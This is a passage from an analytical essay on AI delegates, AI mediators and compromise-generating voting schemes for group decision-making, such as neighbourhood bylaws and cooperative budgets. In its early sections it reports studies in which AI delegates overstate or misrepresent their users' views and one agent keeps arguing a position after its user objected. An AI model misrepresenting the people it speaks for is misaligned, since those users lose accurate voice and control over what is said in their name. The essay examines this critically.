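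That is plausible, but the scores cannot establish it, because they compare the opinions with each other and not with what the users think. If the users agree, their agents should write similar opinions, and an agent that invented eccentric views would improve the diversity score while misrepresenting its user. The interview figure also rests on only 33 opinions, from people who chose a topic and answered questions about it. Such people may have more distinctive views to begin with. A proper test would ask the same people to state their own views and compare these with what their agents had written unprompted.

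*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a test closer to this. People helped build agents that stated their preferences, and then both the people and the agents answered new questions, including one about slowing electric-car charging when renewable power is scarce. Agreement between a person and their agent ranged from almost none to complete. The agents did well where people mostly gave the same answer and worse where people were split, which is where a group most needs them to be right. On the charging question, whenever a person and their agent disagreed about whether to support the proposal, the agent was in favour and the person against. Across 150 delegates, errors in the same direction would add up instead of partly cancelling out as random errors would.

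Habermolt relies on users to correct such errors, but only 8 of the 91 users with an opinion from a platform-hosted agent had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their opinions or may never have looked at them.

In a dozen recorded exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong. Several users toned down claims, for instance by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position the agent had left out. The platform instructs agents not to hedge, which may explain some of the overstatement. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent's rewrite conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. About half of these exchanges followed an email that pointed users to risky actions, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are.

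The lack of revision is a problem for the argument from attention. Delegates exist because people have no time to take part, yet the safeguard depends on the same people finding time to check. A correction changes the memory but not the opinions the agent has already contributed elsewhere, so a more active agent leaves more to put right. Low and colleagues reply that checking could take much less effort. The platform could ask for confirmation while users are already on the site, and a better-organised memory would let one correction reach every opinion that depended on it. Reading one flagged sentence is quicker than attending a meeting, but the software that chooses the sentence checks it against the stored memory, so it will miss errors in the memory itself.

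### How people feel about being represented

Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment with 746 people in the United States. Each person helped divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as deepfakes, where the priorities were detection tools, public education, penalties and removal. Each did this in three ways, in random order. In one, they spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone.

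On a ten-point scale, people rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, having a delegate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The delegate therefore closed about half the gap between the single AI and taking part in person. In questionnaires, it closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. However, nobody in the study talked to another human participant. When asked to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, people split evenly.

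Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt the agent had been "steamrolled". If people prefer to speak for themselves for reasons other than accuracy, better delegates may not close the rest of the gap.

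Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support active citizenship, not replace it, and active citizenship includes reconsidering one's own views. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after a delegate spoke for them, and by 15.4 after they spoke themselves. People may reconsider almost as much when a delegate speaks for them, but some of the shift may also come from answering the same question twice. Participants' budgets also shifted after the single AI wrote a budget without any discussion, and the experiment had no comparison in which nothing happened between the two answers.

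### Unequal delegates and similar delegates

Even accurate delegates can give some people more influence than others. In 6,000 further discussions with simulated principals, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and scored how closely the group's budget matched what each principal wanted, with 100 meaning an exact match. Having a delegate in the discussion raised a principal's score by 6.2 points compared with having none. Telling the delegate to state the principal's preferred numbers added about 2.5 points. Writing messages of 100 words instead of five added about 3.4, and making the agent as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible added nearly as much. Exaggerating the numbers worked no better than stating them honestly, and a more analytical style made no difference. In a separate experiment with models from several companies, the choice of model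 also mattered.

Knowing how to instruct its agent could thus increase a household's gain from being represented by roughly half. One reply is that human meetings are unequal too, and software can enforce an equal word count more easily than a chair can quieten a talkative neighbour. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but nobody has tested this in this setting. It is harder to see what rule would stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

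Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, raises the separate concern that many delegates built on a few similar models may not differ from one another as much as people do. He reviewed 1,980 runs in which five AI agents discussed topics that human citizens' assemblies had also considered. Before discussion, the agents' survey answers were about a third as far apart as the humans'. Discussion then brought the humans closer together and moved the agents slightly further apart.

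Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair in a group, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the relevant considerations and the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs).

Two people can score 1 on the index even if they disagree about everything, as long as they disagree as much about the reasons as about the policies. Deliberation raised the index by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies. Among AI agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by 0.029, but it fell on some ethically contested topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform.

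On this evidence, Flechtner criticises both Habermolt and the work of Jarrett and colleagues for assuming that agents reason roughly as citizens would. That criticism is somewhat too broad. In the main study, all the agents in a group had the same instructions and represented nobody, so their agreement is unsurprising. A pilot study came closer to delegation by giving agents opposing outlooks drawn from real participants' answers. These agents started further apart than the humans had, but the index still did not improve. The humans had mainly converged on policy preferences, whereas the agents converged on the considerations and did not change their preferences. The pilot covered only three topics, and the main study used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1, so newer or specially trained models may do better.

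This matters less if the delegate only has to carry a settled view into a vote, since it then has no need to change its position. But some people would have changed their minds if they had been there, and by Jarrett and colleagues' definition, their delegates should respond to the same arguments in a way that leads to an equally good outcome. The pilot gives some reason to doubt that they would.

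### An AI that speaks for no one

A delegate has a claim to be heard because it represents someone who does, but an AI participant represents no one, so its claim has to rest on what it adds. Its most modest role is devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the group is about to agree on. People often do this job badly because, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes, they struggle to argue for things they do not believe. They may also make themselves unpopular, a risk that does not apply to software.

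Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who held a minority view. In one condition, an AI posted a challenge to the majority after every eight messages, usually as a question. This improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. Juniors took part more in this condition but felt less safe and less satisfied, even though the seniors could not tell the juniors' messages from the AI's own challenges. On this evidence, an AI may help dissenters more by raising its own objections than by passing on theirs in disguise.

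In interviews for an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior said of the AI's dissent, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw little point in the extra effort if the decision came out the same. A group may not need an AI with opinions to decide better. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that 15 of 46 groups picked the right candidate for a position on their own, and 26 of 46 did so with an AI facilitator. That task had a correct answer, unlike a dispute over holiday rentals.

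Some designers use AI to speak for people who are absent from a discussion. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), AI personas added missing perspectives to real small-group discussions of policy. Participants found this useful, and facilitators thought it made the conversation deeper and more candid. But some found the contributions generic, and some worried that personas would misrepresent the groups they portrayed or replace their real members. A persona of a tenant differs from a tenant's delegate because no tenant has approved it or can correct it.

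KITA AI replaces the whole panel with personas. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (*KITA AI*, 2026) built it for policymakers in response to needs expressed by United Nations stakeholders. A user describes a policy problem, and the system lists the people it affects and gives each persona a background and values. The personas then make proposals and attack each other's. Every objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats an unanswered objection as conceded. If the personas cannot agree, the final report sets out the disagreement, with the reasons on each side and an assessment of each proposal under several value systems. A mediator looking for one acceptable statement could easily leave out that information.

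The system's weak point is the initial list of personas, since a perspective missing from it cannot enter later. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues propose checking the system by re-running past policy debates with only the web pages available at the time, but they report no results. They call it a support tool, "not a decision procedure", and say that nobody should treat its output as a consultation with the population. *OmouAI* (2026), which lets a user argue with personas of their choice, comes with a similar warning.

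AI is most involved when agents join a group as ordinary members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 play a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and gradually settled on common wording. Players did not know which partners were AI. When three of the 24 were agents, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. When a third were agents, they were 23% less alike, because neither side fully adapted to the other. When three-quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but the groups adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares where people had seen a sitting rabbit.

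People in the groups with the most agents agreed with the final description less than people in groups with few agents, but they were more willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI. Describing a shape involves no conflict of interest, and the exact proportions may depend on the model. Still, the agents had no vote, no special role and no instructions to persuade anyone. They shifted the result by starting out similar to each other and changing less than the people did.

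### Whether such a voice should have standing

The best argument for hearing an AI participant comes from Habermas's theory of deliberation, which holds that the better argument should prevail, whoever makes it. If an AI points out that a rental clause would also ban house-sitting, the association would be foolish to ignore the flaw just because an AI found it. A model may also know how hundreds of other towns have handled rentals. It can contribute unusual ideas too, though asking it many times mostly produces common ones. When Anthis and colleagues had AI agents draft rules for groups of AI agents working together, some borrowed from the laws that protect human whistleblowers. But only 35 of the 1,000 resulting policies protected agents that report problems, while 916 required human approval for certain actions.

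Flechtner would accept AI as a tool that helps people reason but not as an "epistemic agent", a participant whose contributions count as reasoning in their own right. The house-sitting example suggests that a group can take an argument seriously without deferring to whoever made it, because members can read the clause and judge for themselves. This works less well for claims they cannot easily check. *Simulating Ethics* (2025), which describes AI panels on medical dilemmas, warns that personas may make unsupported claims or get their sources wrong even when instructed to cite them. Checking those claims takes up attention that was already scarce.

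Another objection is that an AI has no stake in the outcome, whereas a neighbour who argues for more rentals will have to live with the noise. But expert witnesses have no stake either, and Rousseau thought this made foreigners better at drafting laws, though he also thought they should have no say in passing them. A lack of stake is therefore a much better reason to deny an AI a vote than to refuse to listen to it.

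Accountability is the harder problem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that democracy requires citizens to share control equally, and that handing decisions to AI cannot guarantee this. People cannot readily see how a model weighs what they tell it, and to hold someone accountable they need that someone to have a consistent character, so that they know what to expect. The argument is about replacing votes with AI, but it also counts against giving an AI a vote of its own. A group could respond by fixing the model version, publishing its instructions and making its operator answer for what it does, which would give members someone to complain to. But if the operator chooses the instructions and answers for the AI's vote, it is hard to see how that vote differs from a second vote for the operator.

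Equal voting also assumes that members can be counted, but an operator can run the same model as one member or as fifty. Withholding the vote does not solve this problem, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' game changed the result just by talking. One AI at a meeting of twenty residents would be well below the one-eighth share at which people still led the group to agreement. Ten AIs would make up a third of the room, the share at which agreement was weakest.

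## The case for admitting proposals from any source

The objections to giving an AI a vote concern who should vote, so they are not reasons to reject a clause that an AI has written. In Shapiro and Talmon's scheme, a proposal may come from discussion among members, from an algorithm that combines their votes, or from an AI mediator. The rules determine whether the group may adopt a proposal, regardless of its source.

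Mathematicians treat proofs similarly. Finding a proof can take years, but others can check it, so its validity does not depend on who found it. Bylaws are also harder to find than to check. Computing the best text from everyone's preferred texts is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time for every case, but scoring an existing text is quick. A group could therefore let anyone search for a text and do the checking itself. However, the comparison with proofs holds only to the extent that the group can check texts well, and methods for checking written rules are still poor.

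### Coalitions that need a compromise

The scheme builds on an earlier model of how a community finds a widely supported proposal when nobody fixes the options in advance. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that democracy requires equality in deciding what to vote on as well as in voting.

In the model, each member has an ideal point, the option she likes best, and she likes a proposal less the farther it is from that point. She will support any proposal that is closer to her ideal point than the status quo is. Members form coalitions, each around one proposal. They want to back a winner, so they will accept a proposal they like less to be in a larger coalition. One member may switch to a coalition at least as large as her own. A whole coalition may join another and adopt its proposal, or two may merge around a new proposal that all their members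 accept. The willing members of two coalitions may also form a larger one around a new proposal, without the rest. The process succeeds if everyone who supports the most popular proposal ends up in one coalition behind it.

When the options lie on a line, such as the number of rental nights allowed each year, joining existing proposals is enough. On a plane, members may need to invent new ones. For example, the status quo might sit at the bottom of a map, with one camp at the upper left and another at the upper right. If each camp prefers the status quo to the other's proposal, neither will move. A point midway between the camps is closer to everyone than the status quo, but somebody has to think of it. Elkind and colleagues prove that the last kind of move, in which some members stay behind, always leads to success in two or more dimensions, provided that members can propose any point in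 the space.

Bylaws often consist of yes-or-no choices, which may leave no midpoint to propose. Suppose five members of the neighbourhood association are considering car chargers, rentals and online meetings, none of which is currently allowed. One member wants only chargers. Two are backing a proposal for rentals only, though one of them would also like chargers. The other two are backing online meetings only, and one of them would also like chargers. A proposal for chargers only would have three supporters, but a member will leave a coalition of two for a new compromise only if the new coalition is larger. Counting the lone member as a coalition, each of the three coalitions contains just one of those supporters, so all three have to negotiate at once. With four yes-or-no questions, reaching a compromise can require five coalitions to negotiate at once.

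Elkind and colleagues left open where the compromises come from. They expected a member or an outside mediator to supply them, and suggested that an AI bot could do so on existing deliberation platforms.

### A mediator that writes the compromise

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, filled this gap with a mediator that they define as a function. Its input is the current set of coalitions *D*, each with its proposal. Its output is two of those coalitions and a compromise point for them to unite around:

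*M*(*D*) = (*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ, *p*).

The mediator chooses the coalitions by first computing the centre of all current proposals, giving larger coalitions more weight. It then draws one coalition at random, with odds that can favour those near the centre or those far from it, and pairs it with its nearest neighbour. Members of both vote on whether to move to the compromise. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

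If the two coalitions have |*C*ᵢ| and |*C*ⱼ| members and proposals *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the compromise is their average, weighted by size:

*p* = (|*C*ᵢ| *p*ᵢ + |*C*ⱼ| *p*ⱼ) / (|*C*ᵢ| + |*C*ⱼ|).

If 20 households want a cap of 30 rental nights and 10 want a cap of 90, the mediator proposes 50, the average weighted by coalition size. The published formula would instead always select the larger coalition's proposal, because it minimises a weighted sum of unsquared distances. Squaring the distances gives the weighted average, which the text version also uses. Weighting by size favours large coalitions, and Briman and colleagues list this dominance as a problem for later work.

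Sentences can't be averaged directly, so in the text version an embedding model converts each coalition's sentence into a list of 512 numbers meant to represent its meaning, and the mediator averages the two lists. A language model then writes ten sentences that combine the originals, and the mediator proposes the one whose numbers are closest to the average.

In simulations, a majority formed after an average of 4.8 rounds with the best of three prompts, and after 5.1 and 5.5 with the other two. The average rose to 7.5 rounds when the model wrote one sentence instead of ten, and to 41.8 when it proposed random sentences. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model combine the two sentences at all. Choosing among ten drafts then reduced the number of rounds by about a third.

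No people took part in these simulations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the members' ideal sentences, which were at most 15 words long and all answered the same request for ways to deal with global warming. Nobody in the simulated community denied the problem or stood to lose from a solution. Even random sentences eventually won a majority, which suggests that these members were easy to satisfy. The mediator also knew everyone's ideal sentence from the start, and the simulation assumed that members prefer whichever sentence is closer to their own in the embedding. The mediator chose its sentences by the same measure, so its good results are circular. Briman and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o mini, a later model, but using a better model would not remove the circularity.

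Some simulated coalitions let nobody leave until enough of their members had approved the compromise. When those members also refused anything worse for them than the status quo, some runs had not finished after 10,000 rounds. Organised factions in real groups may also block a compromise that their members would accept individually.

### The tests a proposal has to pass

Shapiro and Talmon put mediators like this one inside a voting procedure. Every member first submits an ideal option as a sealed vote. Once all the votes are in, everyone can see them, and no one can change them until the decision is over. These ideals are the first proposals, and members can then submit others in a series of rounds.

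Let *q* be a member's ideal, *s* the status quo, *p* a proposal and *d* the distance between two options. The proposal's utility for that member is

*u*(*q*, *p*) = *d*(*q*, *s*) − *d*(*q*, *p*).

A person's utility from a proposal is positive when the proposal is closer to her ideal than the status quo is. It is highest when the proposal matches her ideal, and then equals the distance between her ideal and the status quo.

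A proposal has enough support if its utility is positive for at least σ*n* members, rounded up, where *n* is the number of members. The constitution sets the threshold σ, which must be at least one half and less than 1. With five members and a threshold of one half, a proposal needs three supporters. With 150 households it needs 75, which is exactly half, so an association that wants a majority has to set the threshold slightly higher.

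Several proposals may have enough support, so the scheme also needs a score to choose among them. Shapiro and Talmon mostly use the generalised median. This ranks the members' utilities for a proposal from highest to lowest and takes the one in position σ*n*, again rounded up. For five members and a threshold of one half, this is the third-highest utility, the ordinary median. The score is positive exactly when the proposal has enough support. The proposal with the highest positive score wins, and if no score is positive, the status quo remains.

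Median utility makes it hard for a member to gain influence by taking an extreme position, but it doesn't reflect how much the losers lose. A group that cares about the size of those losses can use average utility instead and keep the same threshold for support.

Proposals that members submit after the vote have to meet five conditions:

- Each member can have only one such proposal at a time.
- The member who submits it must prefer it to the status quo, according to her own vote.
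- Enough members must prefer it to the status quo to meet the threshold.
- It must lie at least a set distance from every vote and every proposal that members have already submitted.
- Its score must be higher than the previous round's winning score, or above zero if nothing won.

The fourth condition keeps anyone from flooding the process with near-copies. It also guarantees that the process ends, because only a limited number of proposals can be that far apart. A decision is final when the same proposal wins two rounds in a row, or when two rounds pass with no proposal having enough support.

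None of the conditions refers to a proposal's author, but the second prevents an AI mediator from putting a text before the group itself. A member who would gain from replacing the status quo with the text has to submit it. She is then its sponsor, but she need not have read it, because software checks her preference by comparing the text with her vote.

In this scheme, nobody votes on the later proposals. The rule calculates who supports each one from the votes already cast. This gives some protection against Rousseau's drafter who persuades without convincing, because eloquent wording cannot change a vote that is already fixed. However, members also cannot act on a good argument until the next decision, or reject a text for a reason that the distance does not capture.

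Members can also amend the distance measure, the scoring rule and the threshold. They use the same procedure, normally with a higher threshold, but changes to the threshold itself follow a special rule, under which an increase needs as much support as the new threshold would require. Suppose the five freelancers in Shapiro and Talmon's cooperative now decide budgets with a threshold of 1/2, and their preferred thresholds are 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 3/4. Raising the threshold to 2/3 would take four members who want at least that much, and there are only three. Those three are enough to raise it to 3/5.

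### A budget for five freelancers

The same cooperative has to divide its budget among marketing, infrastructure and member benefits. At present each gets a third. Distance is the straight-line distance between two budgets, and a new budget needs three supporters. The table gives each member's ideal budget, the result of proposing it, and what the member would gain from a compromise of (0.34, 0.40, 0.27), which adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.

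| Member | Ideal budget | Who supports that ideal | Its score | Member's utility from the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Alice, Bob | −0.067 | +0.015 |
| Bob | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Alice, Bob | −0.158 | −0.042 |
| Carol | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | Carol, Eve | −0.067 | +0.088 |
| Dan | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Dan, Eve | −0.029 | −0.028 |
| Eve | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Carol, Eve | −0.120 | +0.073 |

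Alice's last figure is her distance from the status quo (0.216) minus her distance from the compromise (0.201), a gain of 0.015. Carol and Eve gain more, so hers is the third-highest utility and therefore the compromise's score.

No member's ideal has more than two supporters. If members could propose only their ideals, the old budget would stay, even though all five members want a change and four of the five ideals are some distance from it. The compromise passes with three supporters, whether Carol worked it out on paper or asked an AI for it.

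Shapiro and Talmon report scores of 0.171 for the compromise and about 0.140 for the best ideal, but their own definition of utility gives 0.015 and −0.029. The corrected figures make a stronger case for outside proposals, because on those figures no new budget would pass without the compromise. On the published figures, the best ideal would have passed anyway, and the compromise improves on it.

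The corrected figures also show that the result is narrow, because two reasonable ways of calculating a compromise lead to opposite outcomes. Shapiro and Talmon describe their compromise as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five ideals, but it is close to the plain average. The true geometric median is roughly (0.32, 0.44, 0.24), which is slightly worse for Alice than the status quo, so it would have only two supporters and fail. Bob and Dan are worse off under the compromise that passes, and the scheme gives them nothing like the proportional veto that Chooi and colleagues propose.

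### How much an outside proposal can add

Shapiro and Talmon measure the value of outside proposals with the compromise gap. This is the highest score that any possible option could get, minus the highest score among the members' own ideals:

compromise gap = best possible score − best score of any member's ideal.

When the options lie on a line, the number of members is odd and the threshold is one half, the gap is zero. For any proposal above the status quo, members with higher ideals gain at least as much as members with lower ones, so the member with the middle ideal also has the middle utility. For a proposal below the status quo, the order reverses, but the same member stays in the middle. The score is therefore the middle member's utility, which is highest at her own ideal. When a cooperative sets a commission rate, for example, no drafter can propose a rate that scores higher than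 the one the middle member prefers.

With more dimensions there is usually a gap, which is at most the distance from the best option to the nearest member's ideal. This helps make precise the case for ignoring a proposal's source. If somebody always submitted the highest-scoring option, the group would adopt it no matter who submitted it. The source matters only when the search is incomplete, because a drafter can then win with a text that would have lost to a better one.

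That search may not require an AI. Shapiro and Talmon tested a simple method that computes the midpoint of every pair of proposals and submits the best one if it beats every proposal so far. In the budget example, the method would choose the midpoint of Alice's and Carol's ideals, which scores about 0.044, nearly three times the score of the original compromise.

In simulated groups of 21, the method closed 79–82% of the gap for budgets and points on a plane, and 84–100% for choosing a board or ranking priorities. In groups of five, it closed only 40–52% of the gap for budgets and points on a plane. These averages leave out groups in which no midpoint was an improvement. There were many such groups of five but few of 21. The percentages are also only rough guides because the simulated ideals were spread evenly at random, whereas real opinions tend to cluster. Still, a group of 20 or more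 dividing a budget can probably get most of the benefit of a mediator from a spreadsheet.

### Whether members have a reason to vote honestly

The rule infers support from the votes, so dishonest votes can distort its results. Allowing proposals from any source removes one reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose three members are choosing a point on a map where the status quo is (0, 0) and their ideals are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each ideal has only one supporter, but the first two members both prefer (0.5, 0.5) to the status quo because it is closer to their ideals. If members could propose only their ideals, the first member could get that point adopted by pretending it was her ideal. If she can propose it separately, she can vote honestly and the point gets just as much support.

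Members can still gain from other lies. If the ideals move to (2.5, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1) and everyone is honest, the second member's ideal wins and the first member gains 0.89. But if the first member claims that her ideal is (5, −5), the second member's proposal appears to leave her worse off than the status quo, so it loses its majority. She can then submit her real ideal, which wins and gives her a gain of 2.69, about three times as much.

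To plan a useful misreport, a member has to know roughly how the others will vote, which is why the votes are sealed. Shapiro and Talmon prove that, under the generalised median and a threshold of one half, no misreport weakly dominates sincere voting. This means that for every misreport there is at least one situation in which the member would have done better by voting sincerely.

This is a weak guarantee. The proof requires only one situation for each lie in which honesty does better, and the one it uses is artificial. The other members are divided equally between the liar's true ideal and her false one (with one vote for the status quo if the group has an even number of members), and nobody submits anything further. The proof therefore does not show that honesty is the best choice on average, or in the situations a member is likely to face. The result also does not cover thresholds above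 one half, which constitutional amendments normally use. Shapiro and Talmon expect it to extend to them but have no proof. They have the stronger result, that a member can never do better than by voting honestly, only when the options lie on a line.

The guarantee also assumes that no information leaks before the vote, which is harder to ensure with an AI mediator. A mediator that has interviewed every household can roughly predict how each will vote, and Briman and colleagues' version needs everyone's ideal to work. Anyone who can question the mediator or read its logs could plan the second kind of lie. A group could reduce this risk by letting the mediator see the votes only after everyone else can, but people would then lose the AI's help in working out what they want.

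### Measuring distance between texts

For many decisions, the choice of distance is fairly obvious. The distance between two boards is the number of people who sit on only one of them, and the distance between two rankings is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one into the other. For bylaws, Shapiro and Talmon use an edit distance that counts added and deleted clauses and increases very slightly when clauses are reordered. They acknowledge that this can be badly wrong, since replacing a word with a synonym changes the text but not the rule, and adding "not" can reverse a rule with a tiny edit. They want a distance based on meaning, and argue that any such measure could replace the current one without changing the rest of the scheme.

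Embeddings are the obvious candidate, and Briman and colleagues already use one. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether closeness in an embedding predicts agreement, using 11 datasets from online deliberations and surveys with 1,462 participants. For each participant, they checked whether a text the participant had written was closer to a statement he or she had rated higher than to one rated lower. With four standard models, the preferred statement was closer 58–65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

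Even that modest success was misleading, because people who agree often use the same words, and a model can do fairly well by matching vocabulary. To separate agreement from shared wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 harder cases. Each paired a participant's opinion with two statements, one expressing the same view in different words and the other expressing the opposite view in nearly the same words. The models chose correctly between 6% and 48% of the time. In one example, the participant thought that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The best of the four models rated a paraphrase of this view as less close to it than a near-copy saying that the thing should be illegal and that religion does have a place in politics.

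*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes these models' trouble with negation to how they learn what words mean from the words around them. A sentence and its negation share almost all of that context.

In a vote on bylaws, such an error changes who counts as a supporter. Suppose a household's ideal clause is "Owners may let rooms without the board's consent", and a draft reads "Owners may not let rooms without the board's consent". An embedding that places these close together could record the household as supporting a rule it opposes. Since nobody votes on the draft itself, the household would have no chance to object before the rule took effect.

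Better measures are possible. Blair and colleagues trained a model on cases similar to their hard ones, and it ranked the example about religion correctly, though only by 0.81 to 0.79. They got a much clearer separation, 0.99 to −0.74, by adjusting an embedding with people's votes on other statements about the same topic. This second method also predicted preferences better overall. An association could collect such votes by asking households to rate a few dozen sample clauses, though this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

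A more capable language model might predict directly whether a household would prefer a draft to the status quo. Those predictions would not automatically fit the scheme, because Shapiro and Talmon's proofs require a proper measure of distance between texts. Under such a measure, for example, going from one text to another by way of a third can never be shorter than going directly, and a model's separate judgments may not satisfy this rule.

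The claim that a proposal's source doesn't matter is also weaker when an AI supplies the distance measure. An AI that only drafts proposals leaves the group to judge them. If it also supplies the measure, it determines who counts as a supporter, which is close to counting the votes. A drafter that can consult the measure can also search for wording that scores well without pleasing anyone. The group could guard against this with an ordinary vote on the winning text, but then a persuasive drafter would again have an advantage.

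An AI mediator is most useful for bylaws, which need a drafter who can write, but the scheme does not yet have a reliable way to tell whether members would want the resulting text. A mediator is less useful for budgets, boards and rankings, where the distance between proposals is clear, because simple arithmetic finds most of the compromises.

### What "first-class participants" means

Shapiro and Talmon describe each round as a market in which proposals compete for the highest score, and they call AI mediators "first-class participants" in it. A text from an AI gets the same score as the same text from a member. But the phrase overstates the AI's standing in the scheme. The AI has no ideal on record, so it adds nothing to any proposal's support, and it needs a member to submit its proposals.

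Even when all proposals are treated equally, members with better AI have an advantage. The votes are public by the time further proposals come in, so a member with a good AI can test thousands of drafts against them and submit the one that suits her best among those that would beat the current winner. A member working with pen and paper has the same right to propose but is much less likely to find such a draft. Competition limits this advantage only if other members have similar tools and respond before the same proposal has won two rounds.

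An AI could vote only by becoming a member. Under the scheme, existing members vote on each candidate separately and admit those who reach the threshold set in their constitution.

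## The case for keeping the drafting in human hands

Under Shapiro and Talmon's rules, the budget with the highest score passes, whether members argued about it for a month or generated it overnight with a spreadsheet. Deliberative democrats think a collective decision also needs public argument among free and equal citizens to have authority. In their theory, which the philosopher Joshua Cohen helped develop, those who lose can accept the result because the winners had to give them reasons and answer their objections.

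Suppose an AI drafts a cap of 60 rental nights a year and nearly all of the association's 150 households approve it. The exceptions include a woman who pays her mortgage by renting out her home in the summer. Nobody has had to explain to her why a quiet street matters more than her income, and she has not had to listen to the family next door. A deliberative democrat would say that the association has found a popular cap but has not yet justified it to her.

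### Whether agreement is the point

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) compares the Habermas Machine with Jürgen Habermas's own theory. Because the machine's users write and rank alone, they give their reasons to the software and never have to answer one another.

Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people are open to reaching agreement, from strategic action, in which they only try to get their way. On Palomo Hernández's reading, openness to agreement makes a real argument possible, but the argument does not have to end in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and valued political disputes because they improve people's beliefs. He also wanted every result, and the procedure that produced it, to stay open to challenge. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, likewise questions what kind of agreement a consensus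 generator produces.

Some of Palomo Hernández's criticisms are overstated. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it adds up predicted approval, but that describes a 2022 predecessor, and the later machine combines rankings. He also writes that the design rules out ending without an agreement. The machine always returns a text, but the group can vote it down. His main point still holds, which is that the machine takes people's preferences and looks for a text that fits them, and no one ever has to defend a preference to anyone else.

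Tessler and colleagues reply that mediation is only one part of deliberation. They assume that live discussion happens elsewhere, perhaps with a human moderator. An association could argue for three evenings and then ask the machine for a draft. That would meet most of the objection, but much of the machine's appeal is that it saves people the time they would spend in discussion.

Another reply is that conversation accounts for less of deliberation than the theory suggests. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the political theorist Robert Goodin, who calls the private weighing of reasons "deliberation within". Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. Hélène Landemore and Hugo Mercier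 disagree, arguing that people who reason alone mostly collect arguments for what they already believe and need an opponent to correct them.

### Wording, respect and practice

Technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the machine may create only an illusion of consensus, because it could find "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions". A clause that let owners rent out their homes "for a reasonable number of nights, with consideration for neighbours" might win every vote in the association, but the first owner to rent for 90 nights would restart the dispute, now over what "reasonable" means. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several such critiques that endorsement alone is not enough to judge a text by, and that people must also be able to trace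 how the text represents what they said, and to contest and change it.

Defenders of the machine can point out that its users moved closer on the underlying question as well as endorsing the same wording. They also say a group needs to agree on something before it can act. An association needs a rule about rentals, for example, and can adopt one even if its members still disagree on the underlying question. This argument is reasonable for a clause that sets a specific number, but not for one that only postpones the dispute.

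Sætra's other complaint is that the experiments did not measure whether people came to respect or understand their opponents. He thinks democracy depends heavily on friction between people, because an angry reply can reveal what someone values. Without measurements of respect, it is unknown whether people in mediated groups respect each other less, and arguing in person or online can also make people more hostile. But if respect is one of the reasons for deliberating, the mediator's supporters need to measure it.

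The last objection is that people lose practice in arguing when a machine drafts for them. Someone who has to turn "not every weekend" into a number soon finds that a limit of 30 nights would leave one neighbour unable to pay her mortgage, while a limit of 90 would keep another awake. Someone who reads only the finished clause sees the number 60 and not the conflict behind it. Palomo Hernández compares the machine to a production line that divides up a job and leaves people the simplest tasks, so that they no longer need to be able to argue.

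Supporters of AI mediation can answer that few people get this practice now. Two or three volunteers draft the association's bylaws, and the other households learn nothing from it. Critiquing an AI's draft would give those households more to do. The volunteers would lose practice, as would anyone who might have joined them.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

None of these objections applies to an AI that helps people think but leaves the arguing and writing to them. Li and colleagues tested one with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the Habermas Machine, so the two approaches do not come from rival groups.

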